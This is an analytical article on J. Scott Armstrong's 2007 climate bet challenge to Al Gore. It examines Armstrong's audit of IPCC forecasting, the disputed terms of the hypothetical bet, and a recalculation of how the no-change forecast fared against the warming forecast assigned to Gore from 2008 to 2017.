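# J. Scott Armstrong's Climate Bet Challenge to Al Gore

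## The 2007 challenge and Gore's refusal

In June 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, offered former US vice president Al Gore a ten-year bet on temperature, with each side staking $10,000. Armstrong would forecast no change, and Gore could choose the forecasts of any climate model. Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the hypothetical bet on a website, theclimatebet.com, using a warming forecast that he assigned to Gore. He declared the no-change forecast the winner for 2008 to 2017, but critics dispute that result.

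Armstrong came to the subject as a specialist in forecasting methods. He co-founded the *Journal of Forecasting*, the *International Journal of Forecasting* and the annual International Symposium on Forecasting. He also edited *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), a handbook in which 40 specialists tried to identify which methods work in which situations. Much of the research behind the handbook deals with forecasts of things like annual sales and electricity demand.

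### The no-change forecast and its errors

A no-change forecast takes the latest known value and repeats it for every future period. If last year's average temperature at a weather station was 11.3°C, the forecast for each of the next ten years is 11.3°C. Forecasters also call this the naive forecast, and they use it as a benchmark because a more elaborate method is not worth using if it cannot beat it. A forecaster can recommend it while still expecting change. Armstrong and his collaborator Kesten Green wrote that they did not expect the climate to stay the same, but they thought that nobody yet knew enough about it to make a better forecast.

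Climate records usually give temperature as an anomaly, the difference between a measured temperature and the average over a fixed reference period. An anomaly of +0.2°C means 0.2°C warmer than that average. Anomalies are convenient here because the differences between years matter more than the absolute level.

Armstrong proposed to score each forecast by its error, the distance between the predicted and actual temperatures. The sign of the error would not matter, so 0.1°C too warm would count the same as 0.1°C too cold, and the side with the smaller average error would win. When the economist Bryan Caplan asked about this on the blog Econlib (2007), Armstrong confirmed that the bet was "about the size of the forecast errors, not about direction". A forecast of no change could therefore win even if the world got warmer. For example, if one side forecast a rise of 0.30°C, the other forecast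 none, and the temperature rose by 0.14°C, the first forecast would be wrong by 0.16°C and the second by 0.14°C. Caplan had noticed from *Climate Bet Details* that Armstrong would win if 49% of the predicted warming occurred. He thought a plain bet on up or down would be a better test of whether warming was happening at all. Armstrong replied that better designs did exist, and that he "had to go for something simple".

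### The audit behind the offer

The idea for the bet came from a study of the forecasts issued by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, began by asking 240 experts which source gave the most credible forecasts of global temperature for the rest of the century. Most of the 51 useful answers cited the IPCC's latest report. They then audited the report's Chapter 8, which evaluates climate models.

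They used a checklist of 140 forecasting principles developed from the handbook. Each man read the chapter and then spent about an hour rating it alone, giving +2 where the IPCC's procedure followed a principle, −2 where it did not, and intermediate scores for mixed cases. They could also mark a principle as irrelevant or the information as insufficient. Their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35. They then compared their ratings, averaged some of the scores they disagreed on, and set aside others as too unclear to rate.

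They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant but could not find enough information in the chapter to assess 38 of them. Of the remaining 89, they concluded that the IPCC's procedures violated 72 (60 clearly and 12 "apparently"). The principles they listed as clearly violated include keeping forecasts independent of politics, keeping methods simple, comparing the track records of different methods, and specifying the criteria for evaluating a method before analysing the data.

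Green and Armstrong held that four of the violations were each enough to make a forecast invalid. Under the principles violated, forecasters should first ask whether anyone can forecast the thing better than the naive method does, and they should keep the method simple. They should not develop a model by its fit to past data, since a complicated model can fit the past very well and still forecast badly, and they should test it "out of sample", on data not used to build it. Green and Armstrong concluded that the IPCC's figures were scientists' opinions in mathematical form, that no scientific forecast of global warming existed, and that a claim that the Earth would warm deserved no more credence than a claim that it would cool. With so much uncertainty, they argued, the no-change forecast, on which Armstrong proposed to bet, should do better than the forecasts then on offer.

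Armstrong often said that the IPCC had violated 72 of the 89 "relevant" principles, and in *Scientific Forecasts, Not Scenarios, For Climate Policy* he compared it to a pilot who had violated 80 percent of the pre-flight checklist. But 89 is the number of principles that he and Green could rate. They considered 127 relevant, and the 72 violations make up 57% of those, with compliance unknown for another 30%. Some of the principles also carry less weight than a pre-flight check. By Green and Armstrong's own account, strong empirical evidence supports 31 of the 140, and some of the rest are common sense or received wisdom. The two raters were long-standing collaborators who had both helped to develop the audit software, so their close average ratings don't show that independent raters would agree. They rightly invited outsiders to repeat the exercise, but nobody had done so by the time they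 published. A rating of how someone made a forecast is also at best indirect evidence of how accurate it will be.

### The replies from climate scientists

The climatologist Gavin Schmidt responded within weeks in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists. His main objection was that Green and Armstrong had misunderstood what a climate model is. They had suggested withholding some years of the temperature record and checking whether the models could forecast them, which is how one would test a trend fitted to past temperatures. Schmidt replied that climate models do not use the history of temperature changes to make their projections. They are physical models, and modellers tune them mainly to the present-day climate.

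If that is so, a great deal of evidence counts as out of sample. Schmidt listed tests on the last ice age, the middle of the present warm period and an abrupt event about 8,200 years ago. He also named two predictions that modellers made before the outcome was known. One was of the effects of Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption, and the other was the early warming projections of James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA. Green and Armstrong had given the IPCC a −2 on this principle.

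Schmidt also complained that they had read one chapter of the IPCC report and an unrefereed attack on another report, and had spoken to none of the roughly 20 groups in the world that build climate models. Their published paper describes a somewhat wider search. They went through the reference lists of Chapters 8 and 9 and as many as they could obtain of the 23 papers their respondents had recommended. But they were looking for citations of forecasting research, and they sorted the 788 references in Chapter 8 by title. That search would not find the tests Schmidt had in mind, so most of his complaint stands.

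On whether anyone had tested the models on new data, Schmidt plainly has the better of it. Green and Armstrong also made a narrower point, that Chapter 8 contained no comparison of long-range forecasts, made in advance, against a simple alternative. Schmidt wrote that IPCC projections had already done better than a no-change forecast, but he did not point to such a comparison in the chapter. Reconstructions of past climates do not supply one, and Pinatubo was a matter of a few years. Hansen's projections come closest. (Schmidt's post is also a parody, in which he rates the auditors on six principles of his own and arrives at a "scientific" score of −1.66. His six scores actually average −1.33.)

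Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of another chapter of the IPCC report, said Armstrong had overlooked that the IPCC reports already addressed many of his criticisms. Shortly before the challenge, Trenberth had also written that the IPCC issues projections, which describe what would happen under a given scenario, and not forecasts. Green and Armstrong answered that such a projection is a conditional forecast, and they counted 37 uses of "forecast" and related words in Chapter 8 and 90 of "predict". In The Washington Times in 2013, Armstrong accepted that the projections were not forecasts but objected that people used them as if they were.

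Schmidt criticized the wager as well as the audit. He called the wager "essentially a bet on year to year weather noise" and predicted that hardly anyone would accept. Armstrong's own estimate of his chances partly supports Schmidt's point about noise. After five years, Armstrong wrote that he had given himself somewhat less than a 70% chance of winning, because temperatures vary naturally over a period as short as ten years.

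### The offer and the answers

Armstrong faxed his letter to Gore's office in Nashville on 19 June 2007. In the letter, reprinted in NewsBusters' *Al Gore Has Not Responded to Professor's Global Warming Wager, Media Mum* (2007), he presented the challenge as a joint venture. He said the main aim was to get better scientific methods into climate forecasting, which they could achieve whoever won. He asked for an answer by the morning of 27 June, when he was due to speak at the International Symposium on Forecasting in New York, and said Gore could simply reply "accept," "decline," or "contemplating." He also invited Gore to the symposium and offered to send him a copy of *Principles of Forecasting*.

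The attached terms were blunter. *Will Al Gore Fear A Marketing Professor?* (2007), a blog post, reproduces their opening paragraph, where Armstrong wrote that he and Green had been unable to find any of the scientific forecasts of rapid warming that Gore said existed. He therefore challenged Gore to a contest. Gore would choose any climate model whose workings were fully public, and nobody would adjust its output by hand. Armstrong would use the no-change forecast. They would compare errors at ten weather stations, an arrangement Armstrong later dropped.

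NewsBusters' *Ivy League Professor Bets Al Gore $10,000 He's Wrong About Global Warming* (2007) reprints the financial terms. On 1 December 2007, each man would put $10,000 into a charitable trust, invested in stocks. At the symposium's 2018 meeting, the whole fund, including any earnings, would go to the winner's charity. Armstrong had already chosen the symposium itself as his charity, and Gore could name his later. Some accounts give the stake as $20,000, the sum of the two contributions.

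Armstrong modelled his challenge on a bet that his friend Julian Simon, an economist, made in 1980 with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about whether natural resources were running out. Unlike Gore, Ehrlich agreed to the bet, and he chose five metals that he predicted would cost more in ten years' time. They cost less, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

In *An inconvenient bet?*, a report in his university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, Armstrong said he wanted to encourage other forecasters "to start making forecasts for important problems", not to question whether the climate was changing. Carl Wunsch, an oceanographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the same report that he doubted someone unfamiliar with the relevant sciences could produce a better forecasting model than the people who worked in them.

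Gore first answered in early July, when a representative said that he was too busy to take on new projects, according to Fox News' *Is Al Gore Willing to Put His Money Where His Mouth Is?*. Armstrong told Caplan that month that he had "not given up", that Gore could surely find five minutes in the next half year, and that there was a back-up plan. More emails followed. Armstrong later told Fox News that a spokesman had refused with the words, "Mr. Gore simply does not wish to participate in a financial wager."

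Armstrong guessed at the reason for Gore's refusal in *Wharton Magazine*, writing that Gore was "apparently" holding to a claim that the world was too near a "tipping point" to spend time on further study. Tipping points do not appear in either of the two answers on record, which were that Gore was busy and that he did not want to bet money.

### Gore's "tipping points" sentence

Gore wrote about tipping points, and Armstrong later treated the bet as a test of what he had written. In *The Assault on Reason*, a book mostly about American politics published four weeks before the challenge, Gore (2007) warned of "tipping points" after which people could no longer prevent "irretrievable damage" to the Earth as a place where civilization can live. He wrote that the world could reach that stage "within as little as ten years". He had given nearly the same warning in a 2006 speech, and he repeated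 it in *Moving Beyond Kyoto* (2007), an op-ed on Common Dreams dated 1 July, where he attributed it to "many scientists".

Gore warned that within ten years the damage might become impossible to avoid, not that it would have happened by then, and he gave no temperature forecast. His meaning is fairly clear from an interview the year before, which Appell (2006) quotes in *Ten years*. Asked whether everything had to be done in ten years, Gore said no, that would be impossible. He said the scientists meant that there might be as little as ten years left before a threshold, beyond which the process of degradation would be irretrievable. Hansen similarly described it as ten years in which to change the course of greenhouse gas emissions.

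When the decade was over, Armstrong told Fox News that what Gore had warned of had not happened. But a series of annual temperatures cannot show whether some later damage has become unavoidable. Gore had also made his warning hard to check, because he named no particular threshold and hedged with "could" and "as little as".

When Gore turned the bet down, Armstrong had no forecast of Gore's to score, but he decided to go ahead anyway. His research assistant, a student named Kelly Jin, had already started theclimatebet.com in the week of the offer. Jin reported that the site received about 1,000 hits in two days and that most of the blogs linking to it were critical of Armstrong. In place of a model chosen by Gore, Armstrong used a figure of 3°C of warming per century, which he described as the commonly adopted IPCC forecast. He began to publish monthly updates on what he called the Armstrong-Gore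 "bet" (the quotation marks are his).

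## Choosing the forecasts, the data and the starting point

After Gore refused, Armstrong had to set the terms himself, though two bettors would normally negotiate them. The contest his site tracked was as long as the one he had faxed to Nashville, and he still backed a forecast of no change, but nearly everything else was different.

### From ten weather stations to one global average

Under the June 2007 terms, which NewsBusters reprinted, an independent panel acceptable to both men would have chosen ten reliable, widely scattered weather stations. Each January, both sides would have forecast each station's annual mean temperature for each of the next ten years. Armstrong's forecast would always have been the station's average for the year just ended. By the time of the award in 2018, 55 of each side's forecasts per station could have been checked: ten made one year ahead, nine made two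 years ahead, and so on down to one made ten years ahead. The average error for each lead time would have counted equally, so the single ten-year forecast would have carried as much weight as the ten one-year forecasts combined.

Station readings are fairly easy to check, and forecasts from ten different starting years depend less on one odd year than forecasts from a single start. But temperatures at one station vary much more than the global average, in which hot years in some regions are often partly offset by cool ones elsewhere. A commenter on HotWhopper, a blog that criticizes climate sceptics, put the noise in station data at about 1°C, against warming of about 0.02°C a year, and called the contest coin flipping. Gavin Schmidt's complaint that Armstrong was betting on year-to-year weather noise applies most to this version.

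Mark Boslough, who organized a session on climate bets at a geophysics conference in 2016, added in HuffPost's *Betting on Climate* that nobody uses global climate models to forecast local weather. Since Armstrong had named neither the stations nor the model, Boslough did not think the challenge was a bet. That seems a little harsh, because Armstrong had let Gore choose the model and the panel choose the stations.

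The HotWhopper commenter also objected that the yearly updating "baked" warming into the no-change forecast. This is right about one-year forecasts. Suppose a station warms by exactly 0.02°C every year. Armstrong's one-year forecast is then always 0.02°C too low, because each January he starts again from a level that includes all the warming so far. If he had to keep the 2007 value throughout, his error would grow from 0.02°C in 2008 to 0.20°C in 2017. But weighting the ten lead times equally cancels this advantage. In this example a forecast's error grows by 0.02°C with each year ahead, so the average error over the ten lead times is 0.11°C, the same as for the fixed 2007 value.

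More importantly, a fixed value makes the whole contest depend on one starting year. Suppose the world is warming by 0.2°C per decade, but the starting year is 0.1°C warmer than the trend. The no-change forecast begins 0.1°C too high, the trend reaches it after five years, and its average error over the decade is 0.05°C. A forecast of 0.3°C per decade from the same start also begins 0.1°C too high, but its error grows each year and averages about 0.16°C. The no-change forecast wins easily, even though the world is warming at two-thirds of the other forecast's rate. A cold starting year would favor the warming forecast instead.

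Armstrong changed the terms in stages. In a 2008 version, which HotWhopper reproduces, he kept the stations but proposed to work out the details with the Met Office Hadley Centre. He also proposed to ask an independent board to help design the bet and monitor it, and Gore could have asked the board to consider changes. HotWhopper takes this version to mean that Armstrong had chosen the Hadley Centre's temperature record, but the passage doesn't name a record.

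The tracked version came next, and Boslough dates it to 2009. That date fits *A Predication Market For Global Warming* (Wilson, 2009), which reported on 1 March that Armstrong was about to announce a prediction market on the "climate bet" in which other people would take Gore's side. The tracked contest used one global temperature series, involved no money, and fixed the no-change forecast at the 2007 average.

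The year 2007 was a natural choice because it was the last full year before the forecasts began. Armstrong's short summary from July 2007, quoted in *Climate Bet Details*, is also consistent with using a fixed value, because he set his forecasts equal to "the most recent year prior to the forecasts". But he made the offer before anyone knew how 2007 would end, whereas by early 2009 he could also see the temperatures for 2008. Nick Stokes pointed out on his blog Moyhu (2018) that by December 2007 the satellite record had already fallen almost 0.2°C below the year's average. He thought a real opponent would have objected to adding a steep trend to such a warm start.

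### The case for forecasting no change

*Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2009) sets out the main case for Armstrong's forecast. Green, Armstrong and Willie Soon of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics began with 800,000 years of Antarctic temperatures from ice cores, which show large irregular swings and no obvious trend. They argued that no change is the appropriate benchmark for such a series. An earlier draft, *Benchmark Forecasts for Climate Change* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2008), gives a fuller argument for this benchmark. They argued there that the climate has many interacting causes, whose size and direction are so uncertain that more elaborate methods are unlikely to help.

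They tested the benchmark on HadCRUT, the surface temperature record that the Hadley Centre and the University of East Anglia keep, which begins in 1850. They used each year's temperature as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which gave them 10,750 forecasts. The average error was less than 0.1°C one year ahead, 0.18°C at 20 years, 0.24°C at 50 years and less than 0.4°C at 100 years. The authors thought these errors so small that even a perfect forecast would hardly help policymakers. They also forecast that every year for the rest of the century would stay within 0.5°C of 2008. (By HotWhopper's calculation, 2017 was already 0.48°C above 2008 on the satellite record.)

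The small errors are less impressive than they look. HadCRUT temperatures drift upward, so most of the long-range forecasts must have been too cold, and adding a little warming could have improved them.

The paper also compared a forecast of no change with one of warming at 0.03°C a year, a rate taken from the IPCC. Across forecasts starting in every year from 1850 to 1974, the errors of the warming forecast were 7.67 times those of the no-change forecast. The ratio was 1.45 for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 12.6 for those 91 to 100 years ahead. But the IPCC had projected that rate for the century after 1990, assuming that emissions would continue as usual. The paper defended using it for the 19th century on the grounds that greenhouse gases were growing exponentially then too. But exponential growth can be slow, and Victorian industry emitted only a small fraction of what the IPCC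 was assuming. At 0.03°C a year, temperatures would rise by 3°C in a century. They rose by only a few tenths of a degree in the period tested, so the no-change forecast was almost certain to have smaller errors.

Their other, much more relevant test covered 1992 to 2008, the 17 years after the IPCC made the projection. They ran it on HadCRUT and on the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) satellite record. They ran it from a fixed 1991 value and also with a new start every year. The table gives the total errors of the IPCC rate divided by those of the no-change forecast, so a figure below 1 means the IPCC rate had smaller errors.

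| Temperature record | Fixed 1991 start | New start every year |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| UAH | 1.82 | 0.95 |

With yearly updating, the IPCC rate did better than no change on both records, though Green and colleagues dismissed the 0.012°C difference on UAH as too small to be of practical interest. With a fixed start, the same rate over the same years did nearly twice as badly as no change on the UAH satellite data. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo probably explains part of this, since it cooled the next couple of years and made a warming forecast that began just before them look worse. The tracked bet used a fixed start and the UAH record, the only one of the four combinations in which no change had clearly won. Armstrong had these figures by December 2008, though that doesn't prove he chose the combination because of them.

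Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), two forecasting researchers at Lancaster University, then tested methods more complex than a no-change forecast but far simpler than the IPCC's models. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* compares statistical methods fitted to past temperatures with a Hadley Centre climate model over horizons of up to 20 years. The simpler methods did at least as well as the climate model, but Fildes and Kourentzes regarded their results as further evidence of warming. They also argued that the usual tests of forecasting methods are not sufficient for climate, because carbon dioxide is moving outside the range of past experience. This is a serious objection, from within Armstrong's own field, to any test on 19th-century data. Keenlyside (2011), a climate scientist, called their attempt to bring forecasting methods into climate prediction "a very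 welcome one".

Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013), in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, replied that the Lancaster methods forecast an average of 0.007°C of warming a year, less than a quarter of the 0.03°C they attributed to the IPCC. They also recalculated the errors across 1,190 forecasts per method and found that the no-change method's errors were 2% smaller than the average for the six Lancaster methods, with a larger advantage for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

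Combining the methods, however, gave better forecasts than assuming no change. A forecast that gave equal weight to the Lancaster methods and no change had errors almost 8% smaller than no change alone. The authors had expected this, since temperatures were already known to have risen over the test period. They conceded that their no-change model was "probably overly simple" and that forecasting a trend may help for a few years ahead, with the benefit fading beyond ten. Armstrong's bet was for ten years, so on this evidence a little warming would have been a better forecast than none. His position against a forecast of 0.3°C per decade was still quite strong, because the Lancaster trend was much closer to zero than to 0.3°C.

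### The forecast assigned to Gore

Armstrong's side found no temperature forecast in Gore's book or on the internet, so the bet site used the IPCC's 1992 projection for him. Backseat Driving's *Climate betting update for 2010* (2011) quotes the site's reasoning that Gore had implied rapid warming, "presumably at least as great as the IPCC's 1992 projection". The resulting forecast, the warming line, starts from the 2007 average and rises by 0.03°C a year, or 0.3°C per decade.

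Accounts differ on where the number came from. According to The Idiot Tracker's *Minor myths* (2010), the bet's supporters attributed it to the IPCC's third report, from 2001. The blog gives that report's range as 0.15 to 0.30°C per decade, which would put the warming line at the top. Armstrong's papers trace the figure to the IPCC's reports of 1990 and 1992, and the 2013 paper quotes the later one as projecting "about 0.3°C/decade" over "the next century". So RealClimate (2021) goes too far in saying that Armstrong made up the trend, since the IPCC had published the number, although it did so 15 years before the bet and for a whole century.

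The IPCC's 2007 report, which Green and Armstrong had audited, contained a newer projection for almost exactly the period of the bet. As Stokes quotes it, the projection was "about 0.2°C per decade" for the next two decades under a range of emission scenarios. Green and Armstrong also knew of this lower rate. In the 2008 draft, Green and colleagues ran 0.02°C a year backwards from 1975 to 1850 and found errors 6.72 times those of a no-change forecast, compared with 10.4 times for 0.03°C a year.

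In the published study, they said they preferred the 1992 figure because it had influenced that year's Earth Summit in Rio and because an older projection gave them more years of results to check. Those are sensible reasons in a study of past forecasts, but they don't apply to a bet that begins in 2008. A better defence is that Gore had warned of much more dramatic warming than 0.2°C per decade, and that 3°C by the end of the century was well within what the IPCC considered possible. HotWhopper reproduces the 2007 scenarios, whose best estimates run from 0.6°C to 4°C of warming by the 2090s. But the IPCC expected slower warming in the early decades, and the bet covered only the first of them.

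The choice matters because, as Caplan had noticed, no change wins if slightly less than half of the forecast warming occurs. If temperatures rose steadily from the starting value, no change would beat the warming line with less than 0.15°C of warming over the decade, but would need less than 0.10°C to beat a forecast of 0.2°C. The steeper line therefore let Armstrong win with up to 0.05°C more warming, although it would have helped Gore's side if warming had been very fast.

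### Satellites and thermometers

HadCRUT combines thermometer readings from weather stations and ships. The UAH record starts in late 1978 and covers the lower atmosphere, not the surface. Researchers calculate its temperatures from satellite measurements of the microwaves that oxygen in the air gives off.

In the 2013 paper, Green and colleagues called UAH the most valid global series available. Satellites sample the air over the whole globe and avoid contamination from buildings near the ground. The authors thought that several problems had exaggerated the warming in HadCRUT, including the growth of cities around weather stations, poor maintenance and the loss of remote stations. They also objected to unexplained adjustments. In New Zealand, for example, the official series warmed by 1.0°C per century and an unadjusted one by only 0.3°C. The gap shows that the adjustments matter, but not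 which series is right. In *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, Lott reported that Armstrong gave much the same reasons after the decade ended. A spokesman for the Union of Concerned Scientists told Lott that people should use the weather-station data instead.

Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, noted in 2013 that satellite readings, too, need heavy processing to infer a temperature, and that the two groups doing this got different results from the same source data. Stokes also objected that the IPCC's 0.2°C projection was for the surface. Scoring it against lower-atmosphere temperatures tests it on something slightly different.

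UAH had also shown the least warming of the available records. Around the end of 2007, Reason's *Losing Bet on Climate Change* put the UAH trend at 0.142°C per decade. If that trend had continued from the starting value, the no-change forecast would have narrowly beaten the warming line of 0.3°C per decade, since 0.142 is just under half of 0.3, but it would have lost to a forecast of 0.2°C. So with this record and this warming line, Armstrong could win even if the world kept warming at the same rate. UAH went on to show more warming than HadCRUT over the decade.

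HotWhopper used archived copies of the bet's website to date the switch to satellite data to between September 2015 and March 2016, probably January, and accused Armstrong of moving the goalposts more than eight years after the offer. The switch came earlier. The 2013 paper, dated 1 February, charts the bet's first five years on the UAH satellite record, and in December 2008 the authors had already named "UAH or similar" as the measure for their forecast to 2100. HotWhopper probably found the date when Armstrong rewrote the published terms rather than when he began using satellite data. The rewrite still came very late, and until then anyone relying on the published terms would have expected a different measure.

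The record also changed. The UAH group released version 6 in April 2015, and according to HotWhopper it is the only version that covers the whole ten years. The version in use when Armstrong made the offer seems to have ended in 2010. Two bettors could have agreed beforehand on how to handle revisions, which can change past temperatures, including the 2007 starting value.

### A 70 percent chance of winning

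Armstrong put his chance of winning at a little under 70%, where winning meant that the no-change forecast had the smaller errors. Green later explained, in an article that HotWhopper quotes, that this estimate came from a simulation of the bet over 150 years. HotWhopper ridiculed it as a 70% chance that the world would not warm at all, which is a much stronger claim.

The 70% estimate is rough because a 150-year record contains only 15 separate decades. It amounts to winning ten or eleven of them, so one or two different results would change the figure noticeably. The estimate also assumes that the next decade will behave like the earlier ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

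Even a correct result from a single decade cannot prove much. Armstrong would have lost about three times in ten even if the climate had behaved just as he expected. The 2013 paper also acknowledges that random variation alone was "quite likely" to raise temperatures by more than 0.015°C a year over ten years. Above that rate, the no-change forecast starts to lose to the warming line.

How much a win should count also depends on how often Armstrong would win if the IPCC were right. If that chance were, for illustration, 35%, a win would be twice as likely on Armstrong's view as on the IPCC's, and someone undecided between them should then favour his view by two to one. After a loss, the same person should favour the IPCC's view by roughly two to one. Armstrong wrote in *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* that policy decisions would need forecasts validated over hundreds of years, "not for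 just one decade".

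## Scoring the ten years

The tracked contest ran for 120 months, from January 2008 to December 2017. For each month, the scorer takes the distance between the UAH anomaly and each forecast and adds it to that forecast's running total. The forecast with the smaller total, its cumulative absolute error, wins. If $T_t$ is the anomaly in month $t$, $T_{2007}$ is the 2007 average and $y_t$ is the number of years since 2007, the two totals are:

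$E_{\text{no change}} = \sum_t |T_t - T_{2007}|$

$E_{\text{warming line}} = \sum_t |T_t - (T_{2007} + 0.03\,y_t)|$

The no-change forecast wins a month if that month's temperature is below the midpoint of the two forecasts, $T_{2007} + 0.015\,y_t$. This midpoint is 0.015°C above the 2007 average in 2008 and 0.15°C above it in 2017. If the world warmed steadily by less than 0.015°C a year, Armstrong would win every month. Caplan's 49% remark on Econlib is based on this arithmetic.

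The rule also limits how much one month can affect the score. In a month colder than the 2007 average, the warming line's error is larger than the no-change error by the distance between the two forecasts, however cold the month is. In a month hotter than the warming line, the no-change error is larger by the same distance. That distance is 0.03°C in 2008 and 0.30°C in 2017, so a month at the end of the decade can count ten times as much as one at the beginning.

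### Armstrong's tally and the critics' verdict

After five years, Armstrong reported that his forecasts had been more accurate in 40 of the 60 months and in four of the five years. When the decade ended, he claimed victory. Lott reported that the no-change forecast had been closer in more months than the warming forecast, although the warming forecast had been closer in the last two years.

Counting the months each forecast won does not settle the contest, because a forecast can win many months by a little and lose a few by a lot. But the no-change forecast also had the smaller total error. A HotWhopper reader who recalculated the monthly score, and who thought the whole analysis worthless, put the difference in total error at 2.6°C, or about 0.02°C a month over 120 months.

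HotWhopper nevertheless wrote that Armstrong had lost "by whatever measure", and Nick Stokes, in a comment that the blog quotes, said he would have lost "on any accounting". Both were looking at the fitted trend, the slope of the straight line that best matches the observations. HotWhopper put it at 4.48°C per century for the UAH record, well above the 3°C of the warming line and far from zero. Armstrong would have lost badly if the bet had been about the trend, but he had proposed to score the size of the errors, and on that measure the critics were wrong.

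### The contest in annual averages

To make the result easier to follow, the table uses annual means instead of 120 monthly figures. The means come from UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2022), which gives anomalies relative to the 1991–2020 average. All the forecasts start from the 2007 value, +0.02°C. The last column adds a line rising by 0.02°C a year, the rate in the IPCC's 2007 report. The errors are calculated here from UAH's figures and are not theclimatebet.com's scores.

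| Year | UAH anomaly (°C) | Error of no change | Error of warming line (0.03°C a year) | Error of 0.02°C a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 2009 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2010 | +0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2011 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2012 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2013 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2014 | +0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
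| 2015 | +0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2016 | +0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2017 | +0.27 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | **1.51** | **1.66** | **1.45** |

The no-change forecast had a total error about 9% smaller than the warming line's. It was closer in six years, the warming line was closer in three, and they tied in 2015. In the first five years, the no-change forecast was closer in every year except 2010, which matches Armstrong's tally of four wins.

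At the end of 2015 the no-change forecast led by 0.62°C, but the two hot years that followed reduced its lead to 0.15°C. The year 2016 was an El Niño year, when unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific raises temperatures around the world.

The contest was close to a draw if the no-change forecast is scored against warming of 0.02°C a year, the rate the IPCC was actually projecting for those years. No change loses by only 0.06°C, and monthly scoring could reverse that result, since the monthly gap that HotWhopper's reader calculated was somewhat more favorable to Armstrong than the annual one.

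An even smaller rise would also have beaten no change. Green and colleagues gave 0.007°C a year as the average trend from the Lancaster forecasting methods. A line rising at that rate from 2007 has a total error of about 1.44°C, slightly less than the error for either no change or the 0.02°C line. Armstrong's forecast beat the single forecast he had assigned to Gore, but a forecast of slight warming would have beaten both.

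### Squared errors and a colder start

Armstrong's choice of absolute errors affected the margin. Many statisticians square each error before adding them up, which penalises large misses more heavily, and the largest miss of the decade was the no-change forecast's 0.37°C in 2016. HotWhopper's reader suspected that absolute errors appealed to Armstrong's side because they played down 2016, but the June 2007 terms had named the average absolute error as the criterion before anyone could have known about that year's El Niño.

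The reader also found that lowering the starting value by about 0.04°C would change the winner on the monthly figures. The annual result is also very sensitive to the starting value.

| Scoring method | No change | Warming line (0.03°C a year) | 0.02°C a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors, 2007 start | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Absolute errors, start 0.04°C lower | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Squared errors, 2007 start | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

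When errors are squared, the no-change forecast and the warming line tie to two decimal places, and the 0.02°C line does clearly better than both. If the forecasts start 0.04°C lower, the no-change forecast comes last. Temperatures in the table changed by more than 0.04°C between every pair of consecutive years except 2011–12 and 2013–14.

By UAH's current figures, 2007 was not really an unfairly warm starting point. The average for 2003 to 2007 is +0.01°C, almost the same as for 2007 alone, and the no-change forecast still wins, by 1.51 to 1.60, if both forecasts start from that average. Stokes had a better case when he pointed to how far temperatures had fallen by December 2007. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (January 2008) ranked 2007 as the fourth warmest year in the record and announced that La Niña was cooling the Pacific. La Niña is the opposite of El Niño and usually cools the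 world for about a year, so anyone negotiating for Gore then would have had good reason to expect a cold first year.

### How a steep trend lost to a flat line

A forecast of zero beat a forecast of 3°C per century even though temperatures rose at 4.5°C per century. This was possible because both forecasts had to start from the 2007 average, whereas a fitted trend describes only the slope and can start at any height.

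A least-squares line through the ten annual means is slightly steeper than the monthly one, at 4.8°C per century, and runs from −0.16°C in 2008 to +0.27°C in 2017. The warming line runs from +0.05°C to +0.32°C, so the observed trend is steeper but stays below it throughout the decade. Through 2013, the observed trend is also closer to the flat forecast than to the warming line. Temperatures over the ten years averaged only 0.035°C above the 2007 level, compared with 0.165°C for the warming line. The no-change forecast was therefore close to the decade's average temperature, but it badly missed the upward trend.

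The first year, 2008, was the coldest. It steepened the fitted trend considerably but added only 0.03°C to Armstrong's lead, because the two forecasts had hardly separated. Most of his lead, 0.62°C, came from 2011 to 2014, when temperatures stayed near or below the 2007 level while the warming forecast kept rising.

Green gave a much lower trend in *Tipping point 10 years on*, his February 2018 article arguing that Armstrong had won. As Stokes quotes it on Moyhu, Green put the least-squares trend for the 120 months at 1.53°C per century. Stokes thought Green had miscalculated, since the usual method gives about three times as much. A commenter there guessed that Green had forced his line to start at the 2007 average, and got 1.56°C by doing the same. Fitting such a line to the ten annual means gives Green's 1.53°C, so the guess is probably right.

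Stokes objected that tying one end of a trend to a fixed point is the worst way to deal with a cold first year, because the result then depends heavily on the point chosen. He also argued that a forecast made in advance has nothing left to fit. The forced line does show how fast a forecaster starting from 2007 should have expected the world to warm, which is a sensible thing to ask, but Green was wrong to call it the trend of those 120 months.

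The 1.53°C figure gives Armstrong little support. It is the slope, per century, of the line from the 2007 average with the smallest total squared error, and that error grows equally fast on either side of it. Since 1.53 is slightly closer to 3 than to 0, the warming line would have narrowly won on squared errors. Green preferred 1.14°C per century, which he obtained by minimising absolute errors. Stokes dismissed this as a measure that Green and Armstrong had made up, but it is a standard alternative to least squares and matches the bet's scoring rule.

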